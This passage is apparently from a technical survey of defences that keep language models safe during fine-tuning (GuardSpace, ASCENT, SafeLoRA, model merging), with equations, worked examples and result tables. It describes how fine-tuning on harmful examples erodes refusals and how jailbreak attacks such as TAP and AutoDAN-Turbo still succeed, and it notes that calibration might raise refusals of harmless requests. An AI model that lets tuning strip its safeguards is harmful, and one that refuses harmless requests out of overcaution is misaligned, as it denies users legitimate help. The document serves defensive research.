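GuardSpace applies its restriction to the layer's *inputs*. In *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) feed harmful prompts to the original model and collect each layer's inputs as the columns of a matrix $X$. They then calculate $C = XX^\top$, which records the directions these inputs occupy, and use it in two ways.

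**The covariance-based split.** They decompose $WC$ instead of $W$, and then undo the multiplication:

$$WC = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top, \qquad W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i\,(v_i^\top C^{-1})$$

If $C$ has no inverse, GuardSpace first adds a small positive number to $C$'s diagonal. Pieces with large singular values contribute most to the layer's response to harmful prompts, so GuardSpace freezes them. It uses the 128 pieces with the smallest singular values to initialize the trainable matrices $B$ and $A$.

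**The null-space projector.** The eigenvectors of $C$ with eigenvalue zero are input directions that the harmful prompts never use. If $\hat Q$ contains these eigenvectors, then $P = \hat Q \hat Q^\top$ removes everything else, so $PX = 0$. GuardSpace subtracts the starting value of $BAP$ from $W$ to get a frozen matrix $W'$, and trains $A$ and $B$ inside $W' + BAP$. For the collected prompts,

$$(W' + BAP)\,X = W'X = WX$$

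whatever values $A$ and $B$ take.

Suppose a layer has two inputs, and harmful prompts always produce inputs proportional to $(1, 1)$. An unrestricted update with the row $(3, 1)$ would change the layer's output by 4 on a prompt with input $(1, 1)$. The projector turns this row into $(1, -1)$, which changes the output by 0. The projected update still changes the output on a task example with input $(2, 0)$, but by 2 instead of 6, and it has no effect on one with input $(2, 2)$. The projector therefore blocks useful learning too when task inputs resemble harmful ones.

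The guarantee is narrower than the equation suggests because it covers only the tokens of the collected prompts. This protects the model's choice of the first token of its reply, but not the inputs produced as the reply continues. An exact null space also may not exist. If 520 prompts have ten tokens each, $X$ has 5,200 columns, while the inputs to many layers of Llama-2-7B have only 4,096 dimensions. Unless the columns are highly redundant, no eigenvalue will be exactly zero, and the method has to treat small ones as zero. Even a perfect projector would preserve the original model's mistakes along with its refusals. The earlier result for Gemma-3-12B, where GuardSpace left the ASR at exactly 37.0%, is consistent with this.

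The next table compares the methods on Llama-2-7B-Chat, again with 10% harmful examples in the training data. Each cell gives ASR, then accuracy.

| Method | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.4%, 28.9% | 2.4%, 64.7% | 2.4%, 13.8% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 48.0%, 94.5% | 17.6%, 84.3% | 56.0%, 23.8% |
| AsFT | 6.0%, 93.3% | 4.0%, 84.3% | 14.4%, 26.0% |
| GuardSpace | 1.2%, 95.6% | 2.4%, 85.6% | 3.6%, 28.0% |

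AsFT met the first standard on all three tasks but not the second. GuardSpace met the second by keeping safety at about the original level. It is unclear whether its SST-2 result is a joint improvement or whether it only kept the model as safe as before. The scores rise in steps of 0.4 points, as they would with 250 test prompts, in which case the difference between 1.2% and 2.4% would be three replies. Published figures for the original model on this test also differ (2.4% and 4.4%).

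GuardSpace's advantage in accuracy may come partly from its larger adapter. It trains 128 pieces per matrix, while the AsFT runs used LoRA with a rank of 8.

GuardSpace kept ASR between 1.2% and 3.6% as the harmful share of the GSM8K data rose from 0% to 20%, while ASR under plain fine-tuning rose from 8.8% to 60.0%. On other models, the outcome depended on how much they could still learn from the task. Qwen-2-7B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 49.0% to 65.4% and its ASR fell from 4.8% to 3.2%, a joint improvement if the small fall in ASR is real. Gemma-2-9B would have been better left without fine-tuning, because its accuracy fell from 77.2% to 70.2%, about the same as under plain fine-tuning, and its ASR rose from 2.0% to 2.8%.

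Ablations of GuardSpace show that the projector provides nearly all the protection. On GSM8K with Llama-2, the ASR was 5.2% with the projector alone and 52.0% with the split alone, compared with 3.6% with both. Freezing the weight components that matter most for safety therefore offers almost no protection if new updates can override them. This agrees with the evidence that safety does not occupy a separate part of the weights. Shielding particular inputs doesn't require such a part to exist.

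### Scarce data, stale directions and cost

The amount of safety data a filter needs depends on how the filter uses the data. With just 10 safety examples, SafeGrad had an ASR of 4.6% when it used the KL loss and 31.5% when it used ordinary training on refusals. The KL loss uses the original model's full set of output probabilities, which carries much more information than a single refusal. GuardSpace had an ASR of 24.8% with a projector built from 120 prompts and between 4% and 6% with 220 or more, presumably because the smaller set left many harmful inputs unprotected.

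These figures may be optimistic for data of poorer quality. SafeGrad took its safety examples, harmful training examples and test prompts from versions of the same collection, BeaverTails, whereas developers rarely know in advance what harmful requests users will make. NeuronGuard's test was harder because it used BeaverTails prompts for training but measured refusals on a different set of prompts with jailbreaks added.

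Fixed directions can also go out of date. When Gao and colleagues replaced NeuronGuard's regular search for safety neurons with a one-time search, the ASR under the neuron attack rose from 4% to 29%. This probably overstates the problem for other methods, because NeuronGuard is designed to move safety into new neurons and the one-time search also used a different method to find safety neurons. GuardSpace largely avoids the problem for the prompts it has collected. If every layer's output on those prompts stays the same, so do the next layer's inputs, and the projector remains valid. This protection doesn't extend to other prompts.

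Stronger filtering eventually reduces utility. AsFT's accuracy held steady for penalties between 0.1 and 10 and fell above that. Raising SafeGrad's $\rho$ from 0.5 to 100 lowered the ASR by only one point, from 4.4% to 3.4%, and reduced accuracy by about as much, from 93.9% to 92.8%. None of the main results for SafeGrad, NeuronGuard, AsFT or GuardSpace include a test of over-refusal, so they could miss some loss of general helpfulness.

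The methods differ more clearly in how much computation they need. GuardSpace's extra work takes about 17 minutes before training for Llama-2-7B on one data-centre GPU, and adds nothing noticeable to each step. SafeGrad has to process safety examples at every step and run the original model alongside the one being fine-tuned. A run of 1,000 steps used 27.7 gigabyte-hours (GPU memory multiplied by time), compared with 7.3 for plain fine-tuning. SafeGrad without the original model used 14.4, but its ASR was 11.7% instead of 4.4%. Calculating the safety gradient less often would avoid most of the extra computation, as long as each estimate stays accurate until the next one.

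## ASCENT: repeated safety recalibration during fine-tuning

ASCENT, which Qi and colleagues published in October 2026, estimates the safety gradient once every 16 training steps. It uses each estimate first to move the weights slightly in the direction that should make the model safer, and then to weaken any part of the next task update that pushes the other way. Filters mostly try to keep a model as safe as it was, but ASCENT also tries to make it safer, so it could improve safety and helpfulness together. Qi and colleagues report that it did so in all 16 combinations of model and task they tried.

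### Estimating the safety gradient through a judge

The method needs a safety score that it can differentiate. It uses the average safety of the model's own replies to harmful prompts:

$$S(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,s(y)\,]$$

Here $x$ is a harmful prompt, $y$ is the model's reply, and $s(y)$ is the probability that the judge model, Meta's Llama Guard 3, assigns to the reply being safe. The original model can improve on this score, which it could not do if the score measured closeness to its own answers.

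The difficulty is that a reply consists of discrete tokens. A tiny change in the weights usually leaves every token the same, so the score doesn't move and has no useful gradient. The method therefore replaces each token with a blend of all the tokens in the vocabulary:

$$\tilde y = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{l + g}{\tau}\right)$$

The list $l$ holds the model's raw scores for each possible next token, $g$ is random noise that imitates sampling, and $\tau$ is a temperature. At a low temperature the blend is almost a single token, but its proportions still change smoothly with the weights. The chain rule then gives the gradient:

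$$\nabla_\theta S \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\partial P_J}{\partial q_i}\; M\; \frac{\partial \tilde y_i}{\partial \theta}$$

The first factor is the rate at which the judge's probability of "safe" changes as the reply contains slightly more of each token. The matrix $M$ pairs tokens that have the same text in both models' vocabularies, and the last factor links the blend to the weights. Each estimate uses $N = 50$ prompts from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The calculation drops tokens without an exact match, which could make the estimate worse for Gemma and Qwen than for Llama-3.1-8B, which shares its base model with the judge. However, Gemma had some of the largest safety gains.

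### The earlier work on safety-critical weights

The estimator comes from an earlier paper by an overlapping team. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, used it to rank individual weights by their *expected safety impact* (ESI):

$$\mathrm{ESI}(\theta_i) = \left|\,\sigma(\theta_i)\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial \theta_i}\right|$$

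The standard deviation $\sigma(\theta_i)$, which they calculate from the model's weights, is a proxy for how far fine-tuning is likely to move the weight $\theta_i$. To test the ESI ranking, they added random noise to 1% of the weights of Llama3-8B. Noise on the 1% with the highest ESI raised the attack success rate (ASR) on HarmBench from 15.3% to 59.1%. Noise on a random 1% raised it to only 15.6%. With the best alternative ranking, it rose to 37.6%.

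Two training methods use this ranking. Safety Enhancement Tuning (SET) trains only the top 1% of weights on refusals. It cut the ASR of the Llama3-8B base model from 41.2% to 5.2% in 100 steps, while training all the weights cut it to 4.0%. Safety Preserving Adaptation (SPA), which is for fine-tuning on a new task, freezes the high-ESI weights and trains only the 10% with the lowest scores. SPA nearly preserves the original model's safety but doesn't improve it. Across three models and three tasks, it raised the ASR on HarmBench by 0.1 to 1.1 points, compared with 8.8 to 11.4 points for training a random 10%.

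SPA did less well as a baseline in the ASCENT experiments, where it raised the ASR by 1.0 to 11.5 points. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones because the ASCENT experiments used jailbreak prompts, counted grades of 4 and 5 as successful attacks instead of only 5, and reduced the number of trainable weights in SPA to match LoRA.

ASCENT calculates the judge's part of the gradient more directly than the earlier work did. When Qi and colleagues put the old estimator back and changed nothing else, the ASR was 6 to 8 points higher and utility was 1.0 to 1.6 points lower. Both scores were still better than the original model's in every setting, so the joint improvement doesn't depend on the more direct calculation.

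### The calibration step

ASCENT treats each weight matrix $W$ separately. Let $G$ be the gradient of the safety score with respect to that matrix, with singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ and singular vectors $u_i$ and $v_i$. The *calibration step* is the change that gives the largest predicted gain in safety under limits on its rank and size:

$$\max_{\Delta W}\ \langle G, \Delta W\rangle \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{rank}(\Delta W) \le r,\quad \lVert \Delta W\rVert_F \le \rho$$

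Theorem 1 gives the solution. Write $E_i = u_i v_i^\top$ for the $i$-th piece of the gradient, and let $\kappa = \sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_r^2}$ be the combined size of the $r$ largest pieces. Each piece gets the weight $w_i = \sigma_i/\kappa$, and the best step is

$$\rho\,\big(w_1 E_1 + w_2 E_2 + \dots + w_r E_r\big)$$

The step's predicted gain is $\rho\kappa$. The proof uses von Neumann's inequality to show that the step should align with the gradient's largest components, then uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to show that its length should be split among them in proportion to their singular values. ASCENT uses $r = 32$ and $\rho = 0.02$.

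Suppose the gradient has two pieces, with singular values 4 and 3. Their weights are $4/5 = 0.8$ and $3/5 = 0.6$. A step of length 0.02 moves 0.016 along the first piece and 0.012 along the second, for a predicted gain of $0.016 \times 4 + 0.012 \times 3 = 0.1$. Moving the full 0.02 along the larger piece would give only 0.08.

The theorem considers only safety, not utility, so it can't show that the step is good for the task, or even harmless. It also doesn't show that a low-rank step is better than a full one. Without the rank limit, the best step follows the whole gradient, and its predicted gain of $\rho\lVert G\rVert_F$ is at least as large as the low-rank step's. If the example had a third piece with singular value 2, a full step of the same length would gain 0.108 and a rank-two step 0.1. The reason for the rank limit is the hope that changing fewer directions will interfere less with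 the task, which only an experiment can test.

"Optimal" also applies only within a single matrix. Every matrix gets a step of length 0.02, however weak its safety gradient. If the matrices shared one limit on step length, the optimal update would take longer steps where the gradient is larger. Because the length is fixed, the steps also don't shrink as the model becomes safer.

### Shrinking the harmful part of a task update

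After a calibration step, ASCENT trains on the task and obtains a task update $\Delta W_{\text{task}}$. It then measures how far this update moves along each of the 32 pieces:

$$c_i = \langle \Delta W_{\text{task}}, E_i\rangle$$

A negative $c_i$ means that the update lowers predicted safety along that piece, and a positive one means that it helps. A filter that projected out the whole safety subspace would remove both. ASCENT instead looks for an update that stays close to the original one and pays a penalty only for the harmful components:

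$$\min_{\Delta W}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \Delta W - \Delta W_{\text{task}}\rVert_F^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{r}\big[-w_i\langle \Delta W, E_i\rangle\big]_+^2$$

The bracket $[x]_+$ equals $x$ when $x$ is positive and zero otherwise. Theorem 2 shows that this problem has exactly one solution. It leaves everything outside the 32 pieces alone and replaces each $c_i$ with

$$z_i = \begin{cases} c_i & \text{if } c_i \ge 0\\[4pt] \dfrac{c_i}{1+\lambda w_i^2} & \text{if } c_i < 0\end{cases}$$

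For the same two pieces, with task coefficients of −1 and 0.5 and $\lambda = 1$ (the value ASCENT uses), the first coefficient becomes $-1/(1 + 0.64) = -0.61$ and the second stays at 0.5.

| Singular value | Weight | Coefficient before | Coefficient after | Safety effect before | Safety effect after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8 | −1 | −0.61 | −4 | −2.44 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
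| Total | | | | −2.5 | −0.94 |

The correction removes more than half of the predicted harm, but the update still makes the model less safe. The accompanying corollary guarantees only that the corrected update's predicted effect is no worse than the uncorrected update's. In this example, the predicted effect is negative unless $\lambda$ is at least 2.6. Any gain in safety over the original model therefore has to come from the calibration steps, or from task updates that happen to help.

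### The training loop

Each round has four stages:

1. Estimate the safety gradient of the current model and find its 32 largest pieces in every matrix.
2. Apply the calibration step directly to the weights.
3. Train a LoRA adapter on the task for 16 steps.
4. Shrink the harmful components of the adapter's update, merge the result into the weights, and start a fresh adapter.

An 80-step run has five rounds, so it needs five safety gradients, while a filter applied at every step would need 80. ASCENT produces a full set of weights because neither the calibration steps nor the corrected updates fit into a single small adapter.

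Qi and colleagues chose the 16-step interval by measuring how quickly the safety gradient changes. They computed the cosine between the top 32 pieces at a calibration point and those re-estimated $k$ steps later, then took the longest interval at which this cosine stayed above 0.8 for every model and task. Regular re-estimation partly addresses the worry that curvature will make a fixed safeguard outdated, but the directions can still turn within a round.

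### Results in 16 settings

The experiments covered four models and four tasks: dialogue summaries (SAMSum), news classification (AG News), school mathematics (GSM8K) and science questions (OpenBookQA). Each run used 2,000 training examples, 500 test examples and a batch size of 64, and made about two and a half passes over the training data. To measure safety, GPT-4o judged the models' responses to the 200 jailbreak prompts from JailbreakBench. The table gives the change in utility from the original model, in points, and the final attack success rate (ASR).

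| Model | Original ASR | SAMSum | AG News | GSM8K | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5% | +11.0, 14.5% | +10.0, 5.0% | +4.8, 6.5% | +1.6, 9.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.0% | +17.8, 9.0% | +16.4, 2.5% | +4.2, 9.5% | +10.0, 5.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 37.0% | +15.2, 9.5% | +8.8, 4.0% | +2.8, 1.5% | +6.0, 7.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 25.5% | +20.3, 11.5% | +9.0, 10.0% | +4.2, 11.5% | +2.6, 2.5% |

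ASCENT raised utility in every setting and lowered the ASR by between 14.0 and 35.5 points. The four baselines (SPA, SafeLoRA, SaLoRA and GuardSpace) also raised utility, but none brought the ASR below the original model's in any setting. SaLoRA and GuardSpace came closest, each matching it once with Gemma.

The Qwen3 model is a *mixture of experts*, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. Qi and colleagues had found that the most safety-critical weights in such models are in the experts of the late layers. ASCENT changed only the shared attention weights, not the experts, but the ASR still fell by 14 to 23 points. A method can evidently make a model safer without changing the weights ranked as most important, which fits the evidence that safety behaviour isn't confined to one part of the weights.

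### Other attacks and another judge

A fixed list of jailbreak prompts is a fairly easy test. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti et al., 2024) warns that prompts found by attacking an undefended model give only a lower bound on how often a determined attacker would succeed against a defended one. ASCENT took its 200 prompts unchanged from a set that *JailbreakBench* built for comparing judges.

Qi and colleagues therefore also ran four automated attacks separately against each model trained on mathematics. TAP searches a tree of prompts, PAP uses persuasion, RAINBOW generates varied prompts, and AutoDAN-Turbo is an agent that builds a collection of strategies. They ran each attack on the 313 harmful goals in the StrongREJECT benchmark. A fifth test used 200 prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests. The table gives the ASR averaged over the four models.

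| Test | Original | Best of the four baselines | ASCENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 43.1% | 44.7% | 7.7% |
| TAP | 53.8% | 55.5% | 14.8% |
| PAP | 38.8% | 39.4% | 7.2% |
| RAINBOW | 29.4% | 32.6% | 6.6% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 59.1% | 59.7% | 16.0% |

These results make it unlikely that ASCENT only taught the models to recognise one set of prompts. That was a real possibility, because ASCENT estimates its gradients from HarmBench, and 27% of the behaviours in JailbreakBench come from HarmBench and a related competition. The models are much safer but not secure, since the attacks still succeeded about one time in six in the worst case.

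The evidence also suggests that ASCENT makes models safer, rather than only teaching them to pass Llama Guard's checks, even though Llama Guard is the only judge it trains against. GPT-4o did the main grading, and when Gemini-3.1-Pro graded the same replies, the resulting ASR never differed from GPT-4o's by more than two points.

### Does the first-order forecast hold?

Calibration relies on the gradient to predict what a step will do. The paper bounds the error in that prediction. If the estimated gradient is within $\epsilon$ of the true one and the safety score curves by at most $L$, then for any allowed step the real change differs from the predicted one by at most

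$$\rho\,\epsilon + \tfrac{L}{2}\rho^2$$

With $\rho = 0.02$, $\epsilon = 1$ and $L = 10$, the error is at most 0.022, compared with a predicted gain of 0.1 in the two-piece example. Nobody knows $\epsilon$ or $L$ for a real model, so Qi and colleagues tested the forecast directly.

At each calibration point for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-30B, they tried six steps: the calibration step, its reverse, and two random mixtures of the 32 pieces, each with both signs. They compared the predicted change in safety with the actual change on 100 new HarmBench prompts.

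| Step length | Correlation, Llama Guard | Correlation, GPT-4o | Right direction, Llama Guard | Right direction, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 97.4% | 94.1% |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 96.2% | 92.8% |
| 0.02 (used by ASCENT) | 0.92 | 0.84 | 94.3% | 90.6% |
| 0.04 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 85.7% | 80.9% |

The forecast is good at the length ASCENT uses and clearly worse at twice that length. Including the calibration step and its reverse makes a high correlation easier to get, because their predictions are the most extreme. But the forecast also got the direction right more than 90% of the time, according to a judge that wasn't used to estimate the gradient.

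The fourth-power law of Turbal and colleagues assumes that the original model's safety gradient is zero, in which case no small step could make the model safer. This check suggests that there is a usable safety gradient for these models and prompts. It measured only safety, so it doesn't show the effect on the task.

### How often to recalibrate

When Qi and colleagues varied the interval between calibrations, the trade-off described earlier for dialogue summaries also appeared on the other tasks. The results are averages over all four models and all four tasks.

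| Steps between calibrations | Utility | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 78.7% | 5.5% |
| 8 | 79.5% | 5.9% |
| 12 | 80.2% | 6.6% |
| 16 | 80.7% | 7.5% |
| 20 | 80.8% | 9.6% |
| 24 | 80.8% | 11.7% |

Utility is lower at short intervals, so each calibration seems to reduce task performance somewhat. If the first calibration comes before training, an 80-step run includes four calibrations at an interval of either 20 or 24 steps. The two-point difference in ASR between those settings must therefore come from something other than the number of calibrations, perhaps from outdated safety directions.

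### Which parts of the method matter

Two sets of experiments test the parts of ASCENT, both with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-30B on all four tasks. The first is an ablation that starts with plain fine-tuning and adds one part at a time: a single calibration before training, then the shrinking of harmful components, then regular recalibration. The second has two controls that calibrate every 16 steps, with the same prompts, judge and step length as ASCENT, but train on the task in the ordinary way between calibrations. One control uses the rank-32 step and the other uses the full gradient. The table gives average changes from plain fine-tuning, in points.

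| Training | Utility | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| One calibration, ordinary training | −3.1 | −13.4 |
| One calibration, shrinking | +0.4 | −20.2 |
| Regular full-gradient calibration, ordinary training | −12.7 | −15.5 |
| Regular rank-32 calibration, ordinary training | −6.6 | −13.6 |
| ASCENT (regular rank-32 calibration, shrinking) | +0.9 | −24.4 |

The full gradient improved safety slightly more than the rank-32 step but reduced utility almost twice as much. The first result is expected mathematically, and the second supports the hope that limiting the rank preserves utility. The size of the utility difference is a little surprising, because the two steps would be nearly parallel, with a cosine of at least 0.93, if the gradient were as concentrated as the refusal gradients that Zhang and colleagues measured. This gradient may well be noisier and more spread out because it is estimated from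 50 replies using a judge.

Without shrinking, regular calibration looks like a poor idea. Going from one calibration to five lowered the ASR by another 0.2 points and utility by another 3.5 points. In three of the eight settings, the model ended up worse at the task than before any fine-tuning. Qwen3-30B, for example, scored 89.0% on mathematics, down from 92.4% before fine-tuning. With shrinking, the same four extra calibrations lowered the ASR by a further 4.2 points and slightly raised utility. Most of ASCENT's advantage over simpler versions therefore depends on the correction in Theorem 2.

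### Can shrinking explain the recovered utility?

The control with regular rank-32 calibration differs from ASCENT only in that correction. Adding it raised utility by an average of 7.5 points (6.8 to 8.6 across the eight settings) and cut the ASR by another 10.9 points. Theorem 2 seems unlikely to explain effects this large.

With $\lambda = 1$, a harmful component shrinks to $1/(1 + w_i^2)$ of its size. The squared weights add up to 1, so no component can shrink by more than half, and one shrinks that much only if its weight dominates all the others. If the 32 singular values were equal, each harmful component would shrink by 1/33, or 3%. The correction also acts on only 32 directions in a matrix with millions of entries. If those directions held 1% of the task update's squared length, the part of the update in them would be 10% as long as the whole. The correction would remove at most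 half of that part, changing the update by no more than 5% of its length.

The sign of the effect on utility is also puzzling. Ordinary training updates the model in the direction that reduces the task loss, so weakening part of that update should slow task learning a little, especially when training has to repair damage from the preceding calibration step.

That damage is unsurprising, because the calibration steps are large compared with the training between them. The experiments used a learning rate of 0.0000025, and the AdamW optimiser changes each trained number by at most roughly that amount per step. With the most common starting values for LoRA, 16 training steps can then move a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix by about 0.02, the same distance as a single calibration. This makes it more surprising that a slight change to the task update cancels the control's 6.6-point loss completely.

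One possible explanation is that small corrections compound over five rounds, since each round starts from a slightly different model. But shrinking also recovered about 3.5 points of utility after a single calibration, when there was less opportunity for compounding. The code for the control and for ASCENT could also differ in a way the paper doesn't describe. The code is public, so other researchers could record how much of each task update the correction removes, or shrink 32 random directions by the same amounts and see whether utility recovers just as well. The ablation always adds calibration first, so it would also help to run the correction with no calibration.

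Improving both safety and utility doesn't depend entirely on this step. The simplest version of the method, a single calibration followed by ordinary training, beat the original model on both scores in six of the eight settings, although one of those utility gains was a single mathematics question. Its average ASR was 18.8%, compared with 24.8% for the original models and 7.8% for ASCENT. The size of the improvement does depend on this step, however, and its effect is still unexplained.

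### Refusals of harmless requests

Neither the safety score nor the theorems include a penalty for refusing harmless requests, so calibration could lower the attack success rate partly by making the model more cautious in general.

The model doesn't refuse everything, since it classified 95% of news stories correctly. But news stories and mathematics problems don't resemble harmful requests, so a model could do well on them and still refuse a novelist's question about poisons.

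JailbreakBench contains two sets of prompts that could have tested this. One is the 100 benign XSTest examples that Qi and colleagues left out. The other is a set of 100 harmless requests that Chao and colleagues wrote, one to match each of their harmful requests. For example, one harmful request is for a business model for a fake charity, and its harmless counterpart is for a description of businesses that have illegally used charitable donations. Llama-2 refused more than 60% of these harmless requests, while Vicuna, another open model, refused only 9%, so the test can separate cautious models from permissive ones.

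The ASCENT paper shows joint improvement in task performance and resistance to harmful requests. It leaves unknown whether the models stayed as helpful in general, because it reports no over-refusal rate and measures utility only on the task each model was trained on.

### How firm the numbers are

The safety improvements are far too large to be sampling error. The smallest improvement over an original model, from 25.5% to 11.5%, was a drop from 51 successful attacks to 23. ASCENT's ASR was 15 to 35.5 points lower than that of the best baseline in each setting.

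The utility results are less certain. On the three tasks scored by accuracy, ASCENT beat the best baseline by 0.4 to 1.4 points, or two to seven of the 500 test questions. An accuracy of 90% on 500 questions has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so none of these leads is strong evidence on its own. ASCENT did come first in all 16 settings, which would be unlikely if it had no advantage, but the settings aren't independent because they share test questions. The safer conclusion is that ASCENT matched the baselines on utility. Its gains over the original models are mostly much larger, though the smallest, 1.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, is only eight answers.

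The choice of baselines also favors ASCENT. All four try to preserve the original model's safety, and none trains the model to be safer. A developer who is willing to use a judge and a set of harmful prompts could also mix refusals into the task data, or repair the model with a few safety examples afterwards. ASCENT beats two other ways of using the same safety gradient in the matched controls, but the experiments don't compare it with these options, which take less compute.

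These experiments used only harmless task data, so they don't test how ASCENT would perform if some training examples taught the model to comply with harmful requests. The task updates would then conflict more strongly with safety, and a correction that removes at most half of any harmful component might not be enough.

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no independent replication or published criticism of ASCENT.

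## Correcting the weights after fine-tuning

Filters and ASCENT only help someone who controls the training run. A company that receives an already fine-tuned model, or hosts models for thousands of customers, may prefer to repair the weights after training, which is called post-hoc correction. These methods start from the total task update, $\Delta\theta = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_0$, where $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ are the fine-tuned weights and $\theta_0$ the original ones, and shrink it, remove parts of it or add something to it. Most corrections take seconds or minutes, but the model can't relearn what they delete.

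### Averaging with the original model

The simplest correction is to average the weights from before and after fine-tuning. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, use

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_0 + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{ft}} = \theta_0 + \lambda\,\Delta\theta$$

with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Merging in this form just multiplies the task update by $\lambda$. It needs no safety data, no base model and no extra training.

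Moving only part of the way from the original model to the fine-tuned one shrinks the useful and harmful parts of the update equally, but it can still help because task performance and safety change at different rates along the line between the models. Suppose the task loss is quadratic along that line and lowest at $\lambda = 1$. Moving halfway then gives 75% of the task gain. If the safety gradient is close to zero at the original model, the drop in safety grows roughly with $\lambda^2$, so moving halfway causes only about 25% of the full drop. It is less clear why this should beat training for less time.

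A merged model can perform better on the task than the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning minimises the loss on the training examples, so it may move the weights past the point that works best on new examples. The table gives an example in which the task score peaks at $\lambda = 0.7$.

| $\lambda$ | Share of best task gain, peak at 1 | Share of best task gain, peak at 0.7 | Share of safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|
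| 0.5 | 75% | 92% | 25% |
| 0.7 | 91% | 100% | 49% |
| 1 | 100% | 82% | 100% |

In the third column, $\lambda = 0.7$ gives a better score than the fine-tuned model and does about half as much damage to safety. If the task conflicts with a non-zero safety gradient, the damage is closer to proportional to $\lambda$, so the trade-off is worse.

Averaging can also restore abilities lost during fine-tuning. In *TRACE*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on school mathematics and measured 55% accuracy. Safe Delta, a correction described below that reverts part of the update, raised this to 71%. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang and colleagues measured 76.7% for the same model before any fine-tuning. The two papers' tests may differ in their prompts and scoring, but most likely training made the model worse at mathematics and the correction recovered some of the lost accuracy.

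Farn and colleagues tested merging on Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, each fine-tuned with LoRA for reasoning, medical advice, coding and tool use, with three runs per setting. Plain fine-tuning raised the ASR in every setting. Merging often brought it back near the original model's level while keeping or improving the task score. Dropout and weight decay, two standard ways to limit overfitting, helped only slightly. Merging also restored most of Llama's lost ability to follow formatting instructions. The recovered safety was a by-product, because they chose $\lambda$ by task performance on held-out examples. Merging would have changed nothing if the best score had been at $\lambda = 1$.

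In these results, the corrections roughly restored safety but did not improve it, as one would expect. If a first-order estimate predicts that the full update lowers safety, it predicts the same for any fraction of that update, and a merged model should usually fall between the two models it combines. The experiments also used only harmless training data and tested only plain harmful requests, not jailbreaks.

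### Projecting the layers that look unsafe

Averaging treats every layer alike. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, try to find the layers that do the damage. For each weight matrix, their method SafeLoRA subtracts the base model's weights from those of the safety-trained model to get an alignment matrix $V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{base}}$. It then builds

$$\hat C = V\,(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top \qquad \text{or, much faster,} \qquad C = \frac{VV^\top}{\lVert V\rVert_F}$$

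and replaces a layer's update $\Delta W$ with $C\,\Delta W$ if the two point in sufficiently different directions:

$$\frac{\langle \Delta W,\ C\,\Delta W\rangle}{\lVert \Delta W\rVert_F\,\lVert C\,\Delta W\rVert_F} < \tau$$

The other layers keep their updates in full. Hsu and colleagues set $\tau = 0.35$ for Llama-2-7B-Chat on dialogue summaries, which selected 7 layers, about 11% of the total. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they had to select about 35% of the layers.

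The formulas don't quite match the description of this step as a projection onto a safety subspace. If $V$ is square and invertible, $\hat C$ is the identity matrix and changes nothing. Hsu and colleagues nevertheless found that the step removed most of the harm, so presumably their matrices were close to singular or rounding distorted the inverse.

SafeLoRA's fast version, the default, multiplies each direction by its squared singular value in $V$, divided by $\lVert V\rVert_F$, so it isn't a projection. For a square matrix, the average multiplier is the root-mean-square size of $V$'s entries. Weights in these models are typically a few hundredths, and the differences between two versions are smaller, so the average direction keeps perhaps 1% of its length. SafeLoRA therefore nearly deletes an update unless it lies along $V$'s few strongest directions. On this reading, SafeLoRA is a form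 of merging in which $\lambda$ is 1 for most layers and nearly 0 for the rest.

In an experiment that supports this, Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and then projected every layer. The resulting model behaved almost exactly like the original. Its attack success rate was 3.0%, the same as the original's and down from 95.8% before the correction. It scored 6.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, compared with 6.31 for the original.

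The results for dialogue summaries are a better guide to practical use because the model had something to learn from that task. An attack counted as successful in these tests if the reply contained no standard refusal phrase.

| Training data and method | Llama-2-7B: ROUGE-1, ASR | Llama-3-8B: ROUGE-1, ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.0%, 3.0% | 28.7%, 6.4% |
| Harmless summaries, plain | 49.6%, 9.7% | 49.0%, 7.3% |
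| Harmless summaries, SafeLoRA | 51.0%, 3.9% | 47.6%, 7.0% |
| With 100 harmful examples, plain | 50.7%, 45.5% | 49.4%, 20.6% |
| With 100 harmful examples, SafeLoRA | 49.8%, 8.8% | 49.0%, 10.3% |

When the fine-tuning data was harmless, SafeLoRA restored safety to roughly the original level, with remaining gaps of two or three replies out of 330. When the data included harmful examples, it repaired most of the damage. For Llama-2 fine-tuned on Alpaca, SafeLoRA cut the attack success rate from 86.7% to 6.7% and raised the MT-Bench score from 5.06 to 5.62. The original model was still better on both measures, so a developer who wanted general helpfulness would have done best not to fine-tune. Vishnubhotla and colleagues later got less consistent results on other tasks.

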